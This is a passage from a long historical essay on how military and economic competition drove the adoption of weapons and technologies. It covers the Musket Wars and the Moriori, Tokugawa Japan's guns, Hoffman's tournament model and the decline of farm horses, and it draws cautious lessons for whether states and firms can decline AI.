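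Nobody knows how many people died. The usual estimate is 20,000, about a fifth of the population. Watters gives this as the number killed, while Keane's 20,000 includes deaths from indirect causes. NZHistory says only that the toll may have exceeded the 18,000 New Zealanders who died in the First World War. The National Army Museum's *The Musket Wars and the New Zealand Wars* gives a figure of over 60,000, which includes people whom the victors enslaved or drove from their land.

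Historians disagree about how far muskets caused the wars. Angela Ballara argues that the wars would have happened without them, because Māori had long fought to settle grievances according to custom, and that guns only made the fighting more destructive. She and James Belich think the potato contributed more to the bloodshed, since it fed war parties far from home. If they are right, muskets made defeat worse in a competition that already existed, and a new weapon is hardest to refuse under those conditions.

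### The invasion of the Chatham Islands

The Moriori did refuse. They had lived since at least 1400 on Rēkohu and the islands around it, now called the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Soon after they arrived, their ancestor Nunuku forbade killing. They largely kept his law for centuries and ostracised anyone known to have broken it. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), which contains a history agreed with the Moriori, attributes their egalitarian society to plentiful food and the absence of outside threats.

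In late 1835 about 900 people from two iwi, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, reached Rēkohu in two voyages on a British ship. They came originally from Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, where attacks by the powerful Waikato tribes had pushed several groups south. The newcomers had heard that the islands were attractive and that the Moriori would offer little resistance. The Moriori fed them and nursed the weak back to health. The newcomers then began to claim the land by walking over it, and killed a few people who resisted.

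About a thousand Moriori met early in 1836 to decide what to do. According to the Te Ara encyclopedia entry *The British*, the younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a sacred covenant they could not break. The elders prevailed, and when the Moriori went home, the invaders attacked.

*Introduction* (Solomon, 2019), written by a Moriori leader, puts the Moriori population at about 1,700 in 1835. Fewer than 300 were left by 1848 and only 101 in 1862. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, when slavery officially ended. The invaders killed around 300 people at the start, about a fifth of that total. Many of the others died of European diseases or at their captors' hands, and some from what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. The captors also forbade the Moriori to marry or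 have children, which prevented the population from recovering.

Britain, a stronger power, could have intervened. James Busby, its representative in New Zealand, warned the authorities in New South Wales in 1836 that the expedition would probably end in the "extermination or enslavement" of the Moriori, but they did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but sent no official until 1855. In 1870 a colonial court awarded more than 97% of the land to Māori, although almost all the conquerors had by then returned to Taranaki. The court gave particular weight to conquests before 1840.

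Descendants of the invaders have disputed parts of this history. When Parliament was preparing to put the settlement into law, Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri asked for changes to the summary. The committee considering the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* judged the summary an accurate account of what the Moriori and the Crown had agreed. The Moriori survive, although New Zealand schoolchildren were once taught that they had died out. The trust that represents them had about 2,000 registered members in 2020.

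All four of Schmookler's outcomes occurred in these wars. The Moriori came closest to destruction. Captives who grew potatoes that their captors traded for muskets fit his description of absorption. The forty major migrations that Bentley counts were withdrawals, and most of the iwi that kept their land imitated Ngāpuhi. One outcome could lead to another. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama had moved away from stronger neighbours and then attacked the Moriori, who did not fight wars. Schmookler wrote that escape "can only buy time" for weaker ways of life. Distance had protected the Moriori for centuries, until a European ship could make the crossing in three days.

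### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a weapon it already had. In 1543 Portuguese traders sold two matchlock guns to the lord of Tanegashima, an island in the south, and his swordsmith copied them. Japanese armies were soon using guns in large numbers in the country's civil wars. The Tokugawa family won the decisive battle in 1600 and ruled through a military government, the shogunate, until 1868. The shogunate restricted the manufacture and ownership of guns. At Sakai, one of the main gunmaking towns, output fell from nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year, or perhaps fewer, by 1700.

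Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. According to Kirkus Reviews at the time, his thesis was that Japanese weapons had arguably been ahead of Europe's, but that the Japanese turned away from guns for over 200 years after 1637. Perrin offered this as encouragement to people trying to control nuclear weapons. In *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a historian reviewing the book enjoyed the story but doubted its lessons. The reviewer also could not see how Japan proved, as Perrin claimed, that a no-growth economy could support a prosperous and civilised life.

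Historians of Japan have since shown that the Japanese did not give up guns. Enomoto (2018) collects their findings in *Giving Up the Gun?*. The "sword hunt" of 1588 officially disarmed all villagers, but in practice it mostly regulated who could carry swords in public, a mark of the warrior class. Villagers in parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than a thousand guns and the warriors had 200. Villagers used their guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops.

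The Japanese largely gave up shooting one another. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use guns, bows or spears in disputes over land and water, on pain of death for the whole village. Some villages with hundreds of weapons avoided fighting their neighbours for fear of this punishment. Lords and villagers also kept to an unwritten agreement not to fire on each other. Protesters sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals. Lords feared they would lose their legitimacy if they shot villagers.

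The domains kept registers of guns and left daily control to the villages. When one man asked to keep his gun for another year, his village judged him selfish and gave it to a neighbour it trusted more. The main exception to this restraint was the rising of 1637–38 in Amakusa and Shimabara, in which both sides used guns to kill. Afterwards, the lord of one of the domains involved confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor promptly returned them.

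These findings refute Perrin's story, but they also show that Japanese villagers kept guns as farm tools for more than two centuries while rarely using them as weapons. That may be a more useful precedent, because people who want to restrain a dangerous technology often want to keep some of its uses.

It is less clear whether policy or peace did more to stop the development of guns. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation, and that guns had not simply become irrelevant. But armies at peace need few new guns, and the tournament model of war, in which rulers improve their weapons while they compete for a prize, would predict stagnation even without such a policy. The two causes are hard to separate because the same government kept the peace and limited guns.

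The arrangement was already weakening when foreigners broke it. In the nineteenth century more people lost their land, and some became outlaws with illegal guns. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with an American squadron and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan's matchlocks could not compete with modern artillery. The shogunate and its strongest domains began buying Western weapons, and in the civil war of 1868 some of those domains overthrew the Tokugawa government.

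### Conditions for restraint

The shogunate could punish any village that took up arms and most lords who defied it. No foreign power seriously tried to invade Japan between 1600 and 1853. Officials could see who was arming, because licensed gunsmiths worked in a few towns and the domains registered the guns in their villages.

New Zealand in the 1820s had none of this. No iwi could give orders to all the others, foreign ships kept bringing guns, and it must have been hard to know how many a distant enemy had bought. The trade was much more visible from Sydney, where newspapers printed the ships' manifests, and Hepburn-Roper could use these to count the muskets of the 1830s. Officials there might have been able to limit the supply, but New Zealand timber, flax, pork and potatoes made up a substantial part of the colony's exports, and muskets helped to pay for them.

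The Moriori had no powerful ruler, and the threat of ostracism seems to have been enough to keep the peace in their small society. Even Ngāpuhi sometimes showed restraint without a ruler. In 1819 Hongi's northern Ngāpuhi fought the southern Ngāpuhi with traditional weapons, although they had muskets, because the two sides were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses. So restraint does not always require a central government, but the rule has to bind everyone able to attack. Nunuku's law bound only the Moriori, and Perry was not subject to the shogun's orders.

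Japan came under a single authority because one side won its civil wars, rather than by agreement among equals. That makes it a poor model for rivals with no common ruler, including the states now discussing limits on AI. It is a better model for companies under a strong national regulator, at least in their competition with other domestic companies.

The Moriori case is strong evidence that unilateral restraint can be disastrous when a willing aggressor is within reach, but not that it always is. In both countries, people held the guns and decided when to fire them. These histories are therefore relevant to whether firms and states can decline AI that their rivals adopt, but they provide little evidence about whether AI would displace the people who adopt it.

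### Objections to the parable

Schmookler claims less than a quick reading of the parable suggests. He denies that particular events are inevitable and accepts that silk, antibiotics and the idea of liberty spread because people wanted them. He calls the selection for power an extremely important force in history, but not the only one. He concedes that a conquest between similar societies may not change the defeated society much.

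A more serious objection is that groups often gain strength by cooperating. Tlaxcala brought down the Aztec empire by finding an ally. In New Zealand, Te Wera Hauraki, a Ngāpuhi chief who had campaigned on the east coast, made peace with Ngāti Kahungunu, settled among them and helped to defend them. Ngāi Tahu, in the South Island, were fighting a bitter internal feud in the 1820s and ended it only when Ngāti Toa threatened them all. Once they also had muskets, they became much harder to fight. An aggressive neighbour can therefore favour groups that keep the peace among themselves. A peaceful group may also be able to find protectors, an option Schmookler doesn't list.

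Schmookler could answer that an alliance is a form of power, since he defines power as the capacity to get one's way against the will of others. But by that definition almost any group that survives an attack had enough power, which makes the theory very hard to refute. Jack Miles, the editor who sponsored the book, remarked in *Better Human Story # 5* (2017), an online exchange with readers, that once one has understood the parable, confirmations of it are hard to avoid. He meant this as praise, but if every outcome seems to confirm the theory, it is not much help in predicting outcomes.

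The claim about imitation is easier to test, because one can ask how much a defender has to copy. Iwi that bought muskets changed their farming, forts and tactics, but Bentley finds that their warfare remained distinctly Māori in style, and Ballara thinks custom still determined whom they fought and why. Similarly, a country whose rival hands its army over to AI might need equally capable machines without having to let them make the decisions, unless letting them decide is what wins battles.

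Schmookler's remedy is to reduce the anarchy between societies until they can choose to be "weak but secure and viable". The Moriori asked for something like this in 1862, when thirty of their elders signed a petition to the governor of New Zealand that listed their dead by name and claimed the protection of English law. They were officially released from slavery the following year, 27 years after Busby's warning.

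## Wars among European states and the growth of large states

The sociologist Charles Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He thought war explained much of the decline. Rulers needed armies to survive, taxes to fund the armies, and officials to collect the taxes, so those who built up all three absorbed many who did not. Tilly's account is close to Schmookler's parable but concerns a better documented period, and later scholars have tried to model it and test the models on data.

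### Adaptation and imitation

In 2015 Dafoe, who now works on the risks of AI at Google DeepMind, named the general idea military-economic adaptationism. People take up technologies for many reasons, including fashion, religion and convenience. But groups also compete in war and trade, and a group whose tools and institutions leave it weak tends either to change them or to lose to a group with better ones. In the long run, competition limits which combinations of technology and society can last. Most scholars who used the term "technological determinism" did so to dismiss other people's work, but Dafoe was defending the view, which holds that technology develops partly by its own logic and shapes society in the process.

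He thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, but at different scales. Within one town or one decade, people argue over a technology, adapt it and sometimes reject it. Over centuries and continents, competition has had time to remove or change the groups that chose badly. Tokugawa Japan could neglect its guns for two centuries, but it could no longer do so once an American squadron arrived.

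The appeal to scale makes the thesis harder to test. If a society declined a useful technology and did well, a defender can always reply that too little time has passed. The thesis alone doesn't specify how long a society can hold out or how much of its own way of life it can keep while it adapts. Dafoe evidently doesn't regard the future of AI as settled, since he describes his work as a search for levers that could avoid the risks.

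Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, distinguished two ways competition could produce this result. A state that does badly may disappear, or it may copy successful states. His example of copying in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) was Prussia, which beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 with the help of a professional general staff. Other powers then set up general staffs too. France lost nearly all of Alsace and part of Lorraine, but it survived as a state and changed its army. In this case, the variant that multiplied was a way of running an army, which spread from one existing state to another.

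Waltz noticed that states die much less often than firms, and said he would bet on Uganda to outlast Ford or IBM. If so, competition must shape states mainly through imitation, which is less reliable than elimination. A conquered state disappears whether or not anyone understands why it lost, but a state that copies the winner has to guess which of the winner's habits mattered. After Prussia's victory over France in 1871, for example, the United States Army adopted Prussian-style spiked helmets. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and politicians often believe technology transforms war, and that military historians can make the same assumption without stating it. Sharman, who criticizes the Darwinian account of European armies, doubts that rulers could learn much from their wars, because so many things affected each result.

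### Hoffman's tournament

Competition alone cannot explain why Europeans dominated gunpowder technology by the 1700s. Gunpowder came from China, armies across Eurasia used it expertly, and Indian rulers in the eighteenth century fought one another constantly. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2012) explains Europe's lead with a model that treats war as a tournament.

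Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, which may be land, money or glory. They make military efforts z₁ and z₂, and each unit of effort costs them c₁ and c₂ respectively. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so the first ruler can expect a net gain of

P × z₁ ÷ (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁

He keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings, which happens when P × z₂ ÷ (z₁ + z₂)² = c₁. The second ruler stops when P × z₁ ÷ (z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding these two equations and rearranging gives

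total effort = P ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

The first ruler then wins with probability c₂ ÷ (c₁ + c₂), and his expected net gain is P times the square of that probability. With a prize of 100, the results look like this:

| | Costs of 1 and 1 | Costs of 1 and 3 | Costs of 1 and 3, plus a fixed cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 25 and 25 | 18.75 and 6.25 | 0 and 0 |
| Chance of taking the prize | 50% and 50% | 75% and 25% | 100% and 0% |
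| Expected net gain | 25 and 25 | 56.25 and 6.25 | 90 and 0 |

When costs are unequal, both rulers spend the same amount, 18.75, but the weaker one gets only a third as much army as the stronger one. Total effort falls from 50 to 25. The last column adds a fixed cost that a ruler has to pay before he can fight, perhaps to set up a tax office or a dockyard. The weaker ruler would then expect to lose 3.75 by competing, so he stays out and the stronger one takes the prize unopposed. Two equal rulers would each still expect to gain 15 after paying the fixed cost, so both would fight.

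In Hoffman's model, rulers improve their weapons by using them. Each unit of effort is in effect another chance to find an improvement, and after a war the loser can copy what worked. Suppose each unit has a 1% chance of producing an improvement. The equal rulers then have about a 39% chance of finding at least one, and the unequal pair have about a 22% chance. A ruler whose opponent has stayed out makes no effort and so learns nothing.

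The model therefore predicts that gunpowder weapons will improve fastest where rulers are evenly matched, fight often over valuable prizes and can raise money cheaply. The rulers must also use these weapons and be free to adopt new ideas. According to a review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, European rulers met these conditions. They were almost constantly at war, and spent so much on it that even Versailles took a tiny part of the state's budget. China was usually far stronger than its neighbours, and its most dangerous enemies were often nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of limited use. In Japan, the tournament ended when one ruler defeated the others.

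Competition of this kind can thus bring itself to an end, which a simple picture of endless selection for power leaves out. A larger prize can restart it. If the prize in the example were 200 instead of 100, the weaker ruler would expect to gain 12.5 before subtracting the fixed cost, and he would enter. A country well behind in some technology may rationally stay in the race if it believes the winner will gain enough.

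The two equal rulers would do better to divide the prize and disband their armies, since each would then have 50 instead of 25. But if only one disbanded, the other could take everything with a very small army. The costs in the model are those borne by the ruler. A king who could tax his peasants without provoking a revolt had a low c, however much the peasants suffered, so the progress of European gunnery is not evidence that the competition was good for Europeans.

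It is reasonable to worry that Hoffman knew who had won before he decided which conditions mattered, especially as he had only a handful of large regions to compare. Sharman objects that Europeans had no general military superiority until late in the eighteenth century. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Hoffman is explaining who had the best guns and ships, and an army could have those without being willing to march far from the coast, as the Portuguese found in India.

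### A simulation of the Old World

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, tried to predict where and when large states would arise in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE, which a model of two rulers cannot show. They divided the land into squares about 100 kilometres across and treated every farming square as an independent society at the start. Each society could acquire institutions that help large groups hold together. These institutions took resources to maintain, so societies tended to lose them unless something kept them in place.

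War kept these institutions in place. A society with more of them was more likely to win and less likely to break up, and when it took a neighbour's square, it might replace the institutions there with its own. Horse-based military technologies, such as chariots and cavalry, started on the edge of the Eurasian steppe and made war more intense as they spread outwards, while mountains made conquest harder.

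The model simulated empires and accounted for 65% of the variation in where large states had really existed. When the team removed the spread of military technology but kept much of the rest of the model, including its farmland and mountains, it accounted for only 16%.

A good match shows that war could have produced the pattern, but other causes might produce it too. Anything else that spread from the steppe at about the same speed would also improve the fit, and horses were used for trade and royal communication as well as war. The simulation also tracks institutions rather than people, so it does not record whether the inhabitants of a square that changed hands died, fled or stayed and paid taxes to a new ruler.

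### Seventeen possible causes

Nine years later, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared war with other explanations for why societies become complex. It used Seshat, a databank of world history, to follow 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. The study measured each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. It tested 17 possible causes drawn from a century or more of theory, including irrigation, trade, money, class division, human sacrifice and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing.

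The team tested every combination of the 17 possible causes, more than 100,000 in all, using a score that penalises a model for each extra cause it includes. Agriculture and war were consistently the strongest predictors. The team measured agriculture by its productivity and by how long a society had practised it. The best single predictor was the joint spread of iron and cavalry, and the variety and sophistication of a society's military technology had an additional effect on all three measures. Support for the other theories was weak and inconsistent.

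Causation might run the other way, since a large state can afford more armour and higher walls. The team therefore tested whether military technology in one century predicted a society's complexity in the next, after controlling for its existing complexity. This rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. It cannot show the order of events within a century, which is longer than most empires took to rise, and it does not exclude a third factor that improved weapons first and enlarged states later.

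The military measures also capture warfare imperfectly. The team points out that iron made better ploughs and axes as well as better swords, so part of the effect of iron and cavalry may come from farming. The measure of military technology records what people invested in weapons and defences rather than how many died. The team defends it by reporting a correlation of more than 0.9 with a separate measure of the intensity of warfare.

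Missing records may be the more serious difficulty. Nobody knows much about the government of most societies in 3000 BCE. The team used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and repeats the analysis to see how much the answer changes. This is sound if the gaps are more or less random once the available records are taken into account. But societies leave fewer records when they are small and have no writing, and those are the differences the study examines. Several of the same researchers had already faced this problem in a *Nature* paper on moralising gods, which they retracted in 2021 after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence that a society had none.

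Independent confirmation is scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a survey of mathematical and comparative research on history, lists eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which use the Seshat databank. An error in Seshat could therefore recur in most of these works and be mistaken for independent agreement.

The trend towards larger states was also far from steady. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies often shrank or became simpler, sometimes because they could not devise institutions to control a larger territory. Still, increases seem to have been more common than decreases, as one would expect if some persistent force favoured size.

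### Rivalry and the spread of technology

Records from the past two centuries are much better, so researchers can study whether states adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from one another. In *Technological Change and the International System*, the political scientists Milner and Solstad examined this question for 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008.

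They began with domestic resistance to new technology. People whom a technology would ruin lobby the government to block it. In their model, those people also suffer if their country loses a conflict, so they resist less when conflict becomes more likely. Conflict is more likely when power is evenly spread, because a very weak state backs down without a fight. Like Hoffman, they therefore expect near equals to put the most pressure on one another.

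An index measured how concentrated power was among states, using each state's average share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. If four states held 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the world's power, it would be 0.6. The actual values ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

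When the index fell by one standard deviation, from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, per-person use of a typical technology grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over twenty years, use would roughly triple at the higher rate, compared with reaching 2.3 times its starting level at the lower one. The effect was larger than that of a comparable change in democracy, civil war or war between states.

The analysis has 82,567 observations, but they provide less evidence than that number suggests. All countries share the same index value in a given year, so there are only 188 yearly values to compare, and those from neighbouring years are similar. Milner and Solstad also ran the comparison on yearly averages and still found the link, though it was about a third smaller once they accounted for the spread of democracy.

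Milner and Solstad checked for reverse causation, because steel and energy are signs of technology as well as of power. Removing those two items from the index made the effect slightly larger. Granger tests, which check whether the past of one series helps to predict the future of another, showed that changes in the balance of power came before changes in adoption and not the other way round. Milner and Solstad note that such tests establish an order in time and not a cause. The result also held when they used estimates in place of missing data.

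When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an invader, the effect of rivalry grew by about 20%. This supports the proposed mechanism, though excluding two technologies is only a small test.

The pressure could work without a battle, as it did in Sweden. The Swedish parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways, and a count with royal permission had twice failed to build them with private money. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. The fighting was more than a thousand miles away, and politicians in Stockholm did not at first fear an attack. They had known for years that railways could move troops, but the war made defence feel urgent, and a future finance minister, Johan August Gripenstedt, compared railways to fortifications. Parliament soon agreed to pay. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost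 15% of the government's revenue.

Sweden's politicians acted because they imagined what might happen to a country that fell behind, without anyone having defeated Sweden first. This let them act sooner than if they had waited for a defeat. Because Milner and Solstad chose Sweden to illustrate their theory, the case does little to test it.

The 20 technologies are also ones that many countries came to use widely, which is partly why researchers had collected data on them. The study can show that rivalry made countries adopt such technologies sooner. It provides less evidence about whether a country can decline a technology for good, because a technology that most countries had successfully declined would probably not be on the list.

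Milner and Solstad mention one case in which concentrated power slowed a technology down. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Two dominant states could do this more easily than ten equal ones. An even balance of power, which speeds up adoption, therefore also makes it harder to agree on limits.

### City-states, leagues and weak states

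Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), shows that no single kind of state won quickly in Europe, which suggests that war did not select strictly among them. As the feudal order broke up in the late Middle Ages, kingdoms such as France competed with the city-states of Italy and leagues of trading towns in the north. The largest league, the Hanseatic League, beat the king of Denmark in a war that ended in 1370 and held its last general assembly in 1669. Venice kept its independence until Napoleon took it in 1797.

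Spruyt thinks kingdoms prevailed partly because they fought better, but also because they were better partners in trade and diplomacy. A king could standardise weights and coins across his territory and stop one town from profiting at the expense of the rest. He could also make a treaty and expect his subjects to keep it. The Hanseatic League had no such authority over its members, so foreign governments had reason to doubt its promises. Rulers preferred to deal with other rulers who could keep their agreements, and some towns and princes copied the territorial state or joined one.

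A defender of Dafoe could rightly answer that the leagues and city-states still lost the competition over 500 years, which is the scale Dafoe has in mind. But some twenty generations of Venetians lived under a form of government that competition was supposedly eliminating, and a person deciding how to live or govern would surely count that as success.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), studied every state since 1816 and found that about a third had disappeared, most of them by force. States between two rivals were most at risk, because each rival feared that the other would seize the territory first. Since the Second World War, states have very rarely been destroyed by force. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up, but no foreign state annexed them. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States reversed the annexation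 within months.

Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to promote and enforce. Others would point to nuclear weapons, or to the declining value of land compared with skills and machinery. These causes are difficult to separate because they arrived at about the same time. Many states with weak armies and bad governments have survived, though they would once have been attractive targets for conquest. This is the nearest the world has come to the condition Schmookler wanted, in which a society can be weak but secure. That security depends on the continued support of powerful states, and Russia, one of those states, showed it was willing to break the norm when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

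States that are safe from conquest still compete in technology. Their governments worry about coercion, lost influence and dependence on foreign suppliers, and Swedish politicians built railways before anyone threatened to invade. An international guarantee that no country would disappear might therefore do little to stop countries from adopting AI out of fear of one another. But it would make adopting AI late much less dangerous, which would give governments more room to be careful.

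### The people under new rulers

Between 1500 and 1900, the number of independent political units in Europe fell by 95%, while its population rose almost fivefold. The losers in Tilly's count were dynasties, city councils and prince-bishops. When Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, the king of Hanover went into exile and his former subjects became Prussian taxpayers and recruits. The Polish state ceased to exist in 1795 and was not restored until 1918. Poles suffered a great deal under foreign rule during that time, but they survived as a people.

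The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 may have reduced the population of the German lands by a fifth or more, mainly through hunger and disease. But subjects of the winners and losers alike died, and the war did not replace one population with another.

Larger and better organised states also did not become reliably gentler or crueller towards their enemies. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, coded the wartime conduct of 73 societies and found little or no link between killing enemies indiscriminately and a society's population, levels of government or centralisation. Descriptions of how past societies treated their enemies are patchy, so the study could have missed a modest link. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a more advanced winner will be kinder.

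The winner's purpose may matter more. Basava reviews an earlier study by the anthropologist Keith Otterbein, who suggested that conquerors who want land for themselves may be more likely to exterminate its inhabitants than conquerors who want subjects or slaves. European kings mostly wanted subjects, because peasants paid taxes and served as soldiers. As armies grew, some governments gave their soldiers the vote.

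## Horses, soldiers and what happens when a population is no longer needed

Their usefulness to the winner protected most Europeans whose rulers lost a war. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, rulers and employers may have much less reason to look after those people. No large human population has yet lost all its economic uses, but American farm horses lost nearly all of theirs in about 40 years.

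### Horses and mules on American farms

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). At the peak, the animals ate the produce of about 22% of all harvested cropland. As their numbers fell, farmers used that land to grow food and fibre for people.

Earlier machines had increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum post, gives the example of canals, on which a horse could pull about 50 times as much as on a road. Some observers expected canals to put horses out of work, but cheaper transport led people to move far more goods. Railways did ruin competing stagecoaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to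 and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone in 1900 who reasoned from several centuries of experience would have concluded that machines would not replace horses.

The internal combustion engine took over horses' tasks one at a time. Cities gave up their horses first, and the number kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. On farms, tractors started with ploughing, the heaviest job. White, who wrote an economic history of the tractor, explains that early models could also drive mowers and reapers but were too low and heavy to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. A lighter model that could weed these crops went on sale in the mid-1920s, and in the 1930s rubber tyres made tractors good at hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms could do without horses altogether.

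Farmers kept using horses and mules longest for light work such as planting. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that in 1956 animals still pulled the planters on about 12% of the land that farmers sowed with corn and cotton planters. But two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days that year.

Farms used draft animals and tractors side by side for decades. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. Low prices helped keep the animals in work. The real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925, and feed became cheaper too, partly because tractors had reduced the demand for both. Cheap horses from the North delayed the adoption of tractors in the South.

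Breeders reacted much sooner than farmers. Olmstead and Rhode examine the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. A lasting 10% fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to the whole herd, by about 7% to 9%. By the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15% to 30% of new investment in farm power, although they still supplied most of the power in use. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the population.

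The horse and mule population shrank mainly because owners stopped breeding replacements. Slaughter played a small part at first. In 1940, federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules, equal to 6% of that year's decline. By 1956 the figure had risen to 49% of the annual decline, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

The comparison with people is weakest here. Nobody owns human parents or decides whether their children would be worth the cost of raising, so a fall in the demand for labour would not reduce births as directly. Investment in people could still fall before AI can do their jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that firms and individuals will spend less on training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would hasten the shift to AI.

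### Leontief's comparison

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison famous. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, as horses had in farming. Earlier machines had replaced muscle and made the human mind more valuable, but computers were now replacing mental work too, so he saw no reason why a worker who lost one job should always find another.

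He accepted that lower wages could delay the change, just as smaller oat rations could have delayed the switch from horses to tractors. But machines can keep improving indefinitely, while there is a limit to how little a horse or a worker can live on.

His timing was poor. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, then fell and mostly stayed far below that level in the following decades. Many economists put the horse comparison in a long line of failed predictions. They are right about the forecast, but people who dismissed the tractor because horses had survived the railway were also reasoning from a good record. The outcome depends on whether AI replaces particular tasks, as the railway did, or nearly all of them.

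Leontief did not think people would share the horses' fate. In the same chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, he remarked that the outcome would have been very different if horses could have voted. Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and income that did not depend on wages. He pointed out that social security and unemployment insurance already provided such income.

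### Mass armies

Unlike horses, many men gained the vote while governments needed them as soldiers. If military need helped them win political rights, it matters what created that need and whether the rights outlasted it.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before the railway, an army lived largely off the land it marched through, and a force of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry food and ammunition to millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them, so states could put 10% or more of their population in uniform. In the late twentieth century, missiles and satellites allowed a much smaller force to destroy distant targets precisely, which made huge armies less useful.

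The first test looked for sudden changes in army size at three dates. Armies grew markedly after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war, and shrank after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. There was no clear jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. In a second test, countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Once the analysis included track and missiles, the dates no longer had a significant effect, as one would expect if the technology was responsible.

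The causation might run the other way, with governments building railways because they wanted large armies. Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments expecting war tended to nationalise and redirect their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. Sweden, which began paying for railways out of alarm at the Crimean War, looks like one of the exceptions. Onorato and colleagues admit they have no comparable defence for their result about missiles.

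The same scholars cite research linking the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the share of income going to the rich. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Soldiers' bargaining power may not explain these changes, because wartime governments needed money from anyone who had it, and the wars also destroyed many fortunes.

The evidence on voting rights is mostly individual cases, and these point both ways. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men who had served in the war from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia had conscripted its men since 1814, and until 1918 its parliamentary elections gave far more weight to the votes of rich taxpayers. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most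 of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history and held no free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although it did not want them as soldiers.

Mass service thus seems to have given people bargaining power, though some governments managed to ignore it. Being needed protects people's lives more reliably than their freedom, because rulers who need people can also force them to work or fight, as slaveholders did.

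The history of the Scottish Highlands provides some evidence about what happens when the military need for a population goes away. Before 1746, chiefs valued their tenants partly as fighting men. Then the British government broke the clans' military power, and landlords came to judge land mainly by its rent. Over the next century, many of them evicted their tenants to make room for sheep. The tenants, who had no votes and no secure right to the land, left for the coast, the cities or other countries.

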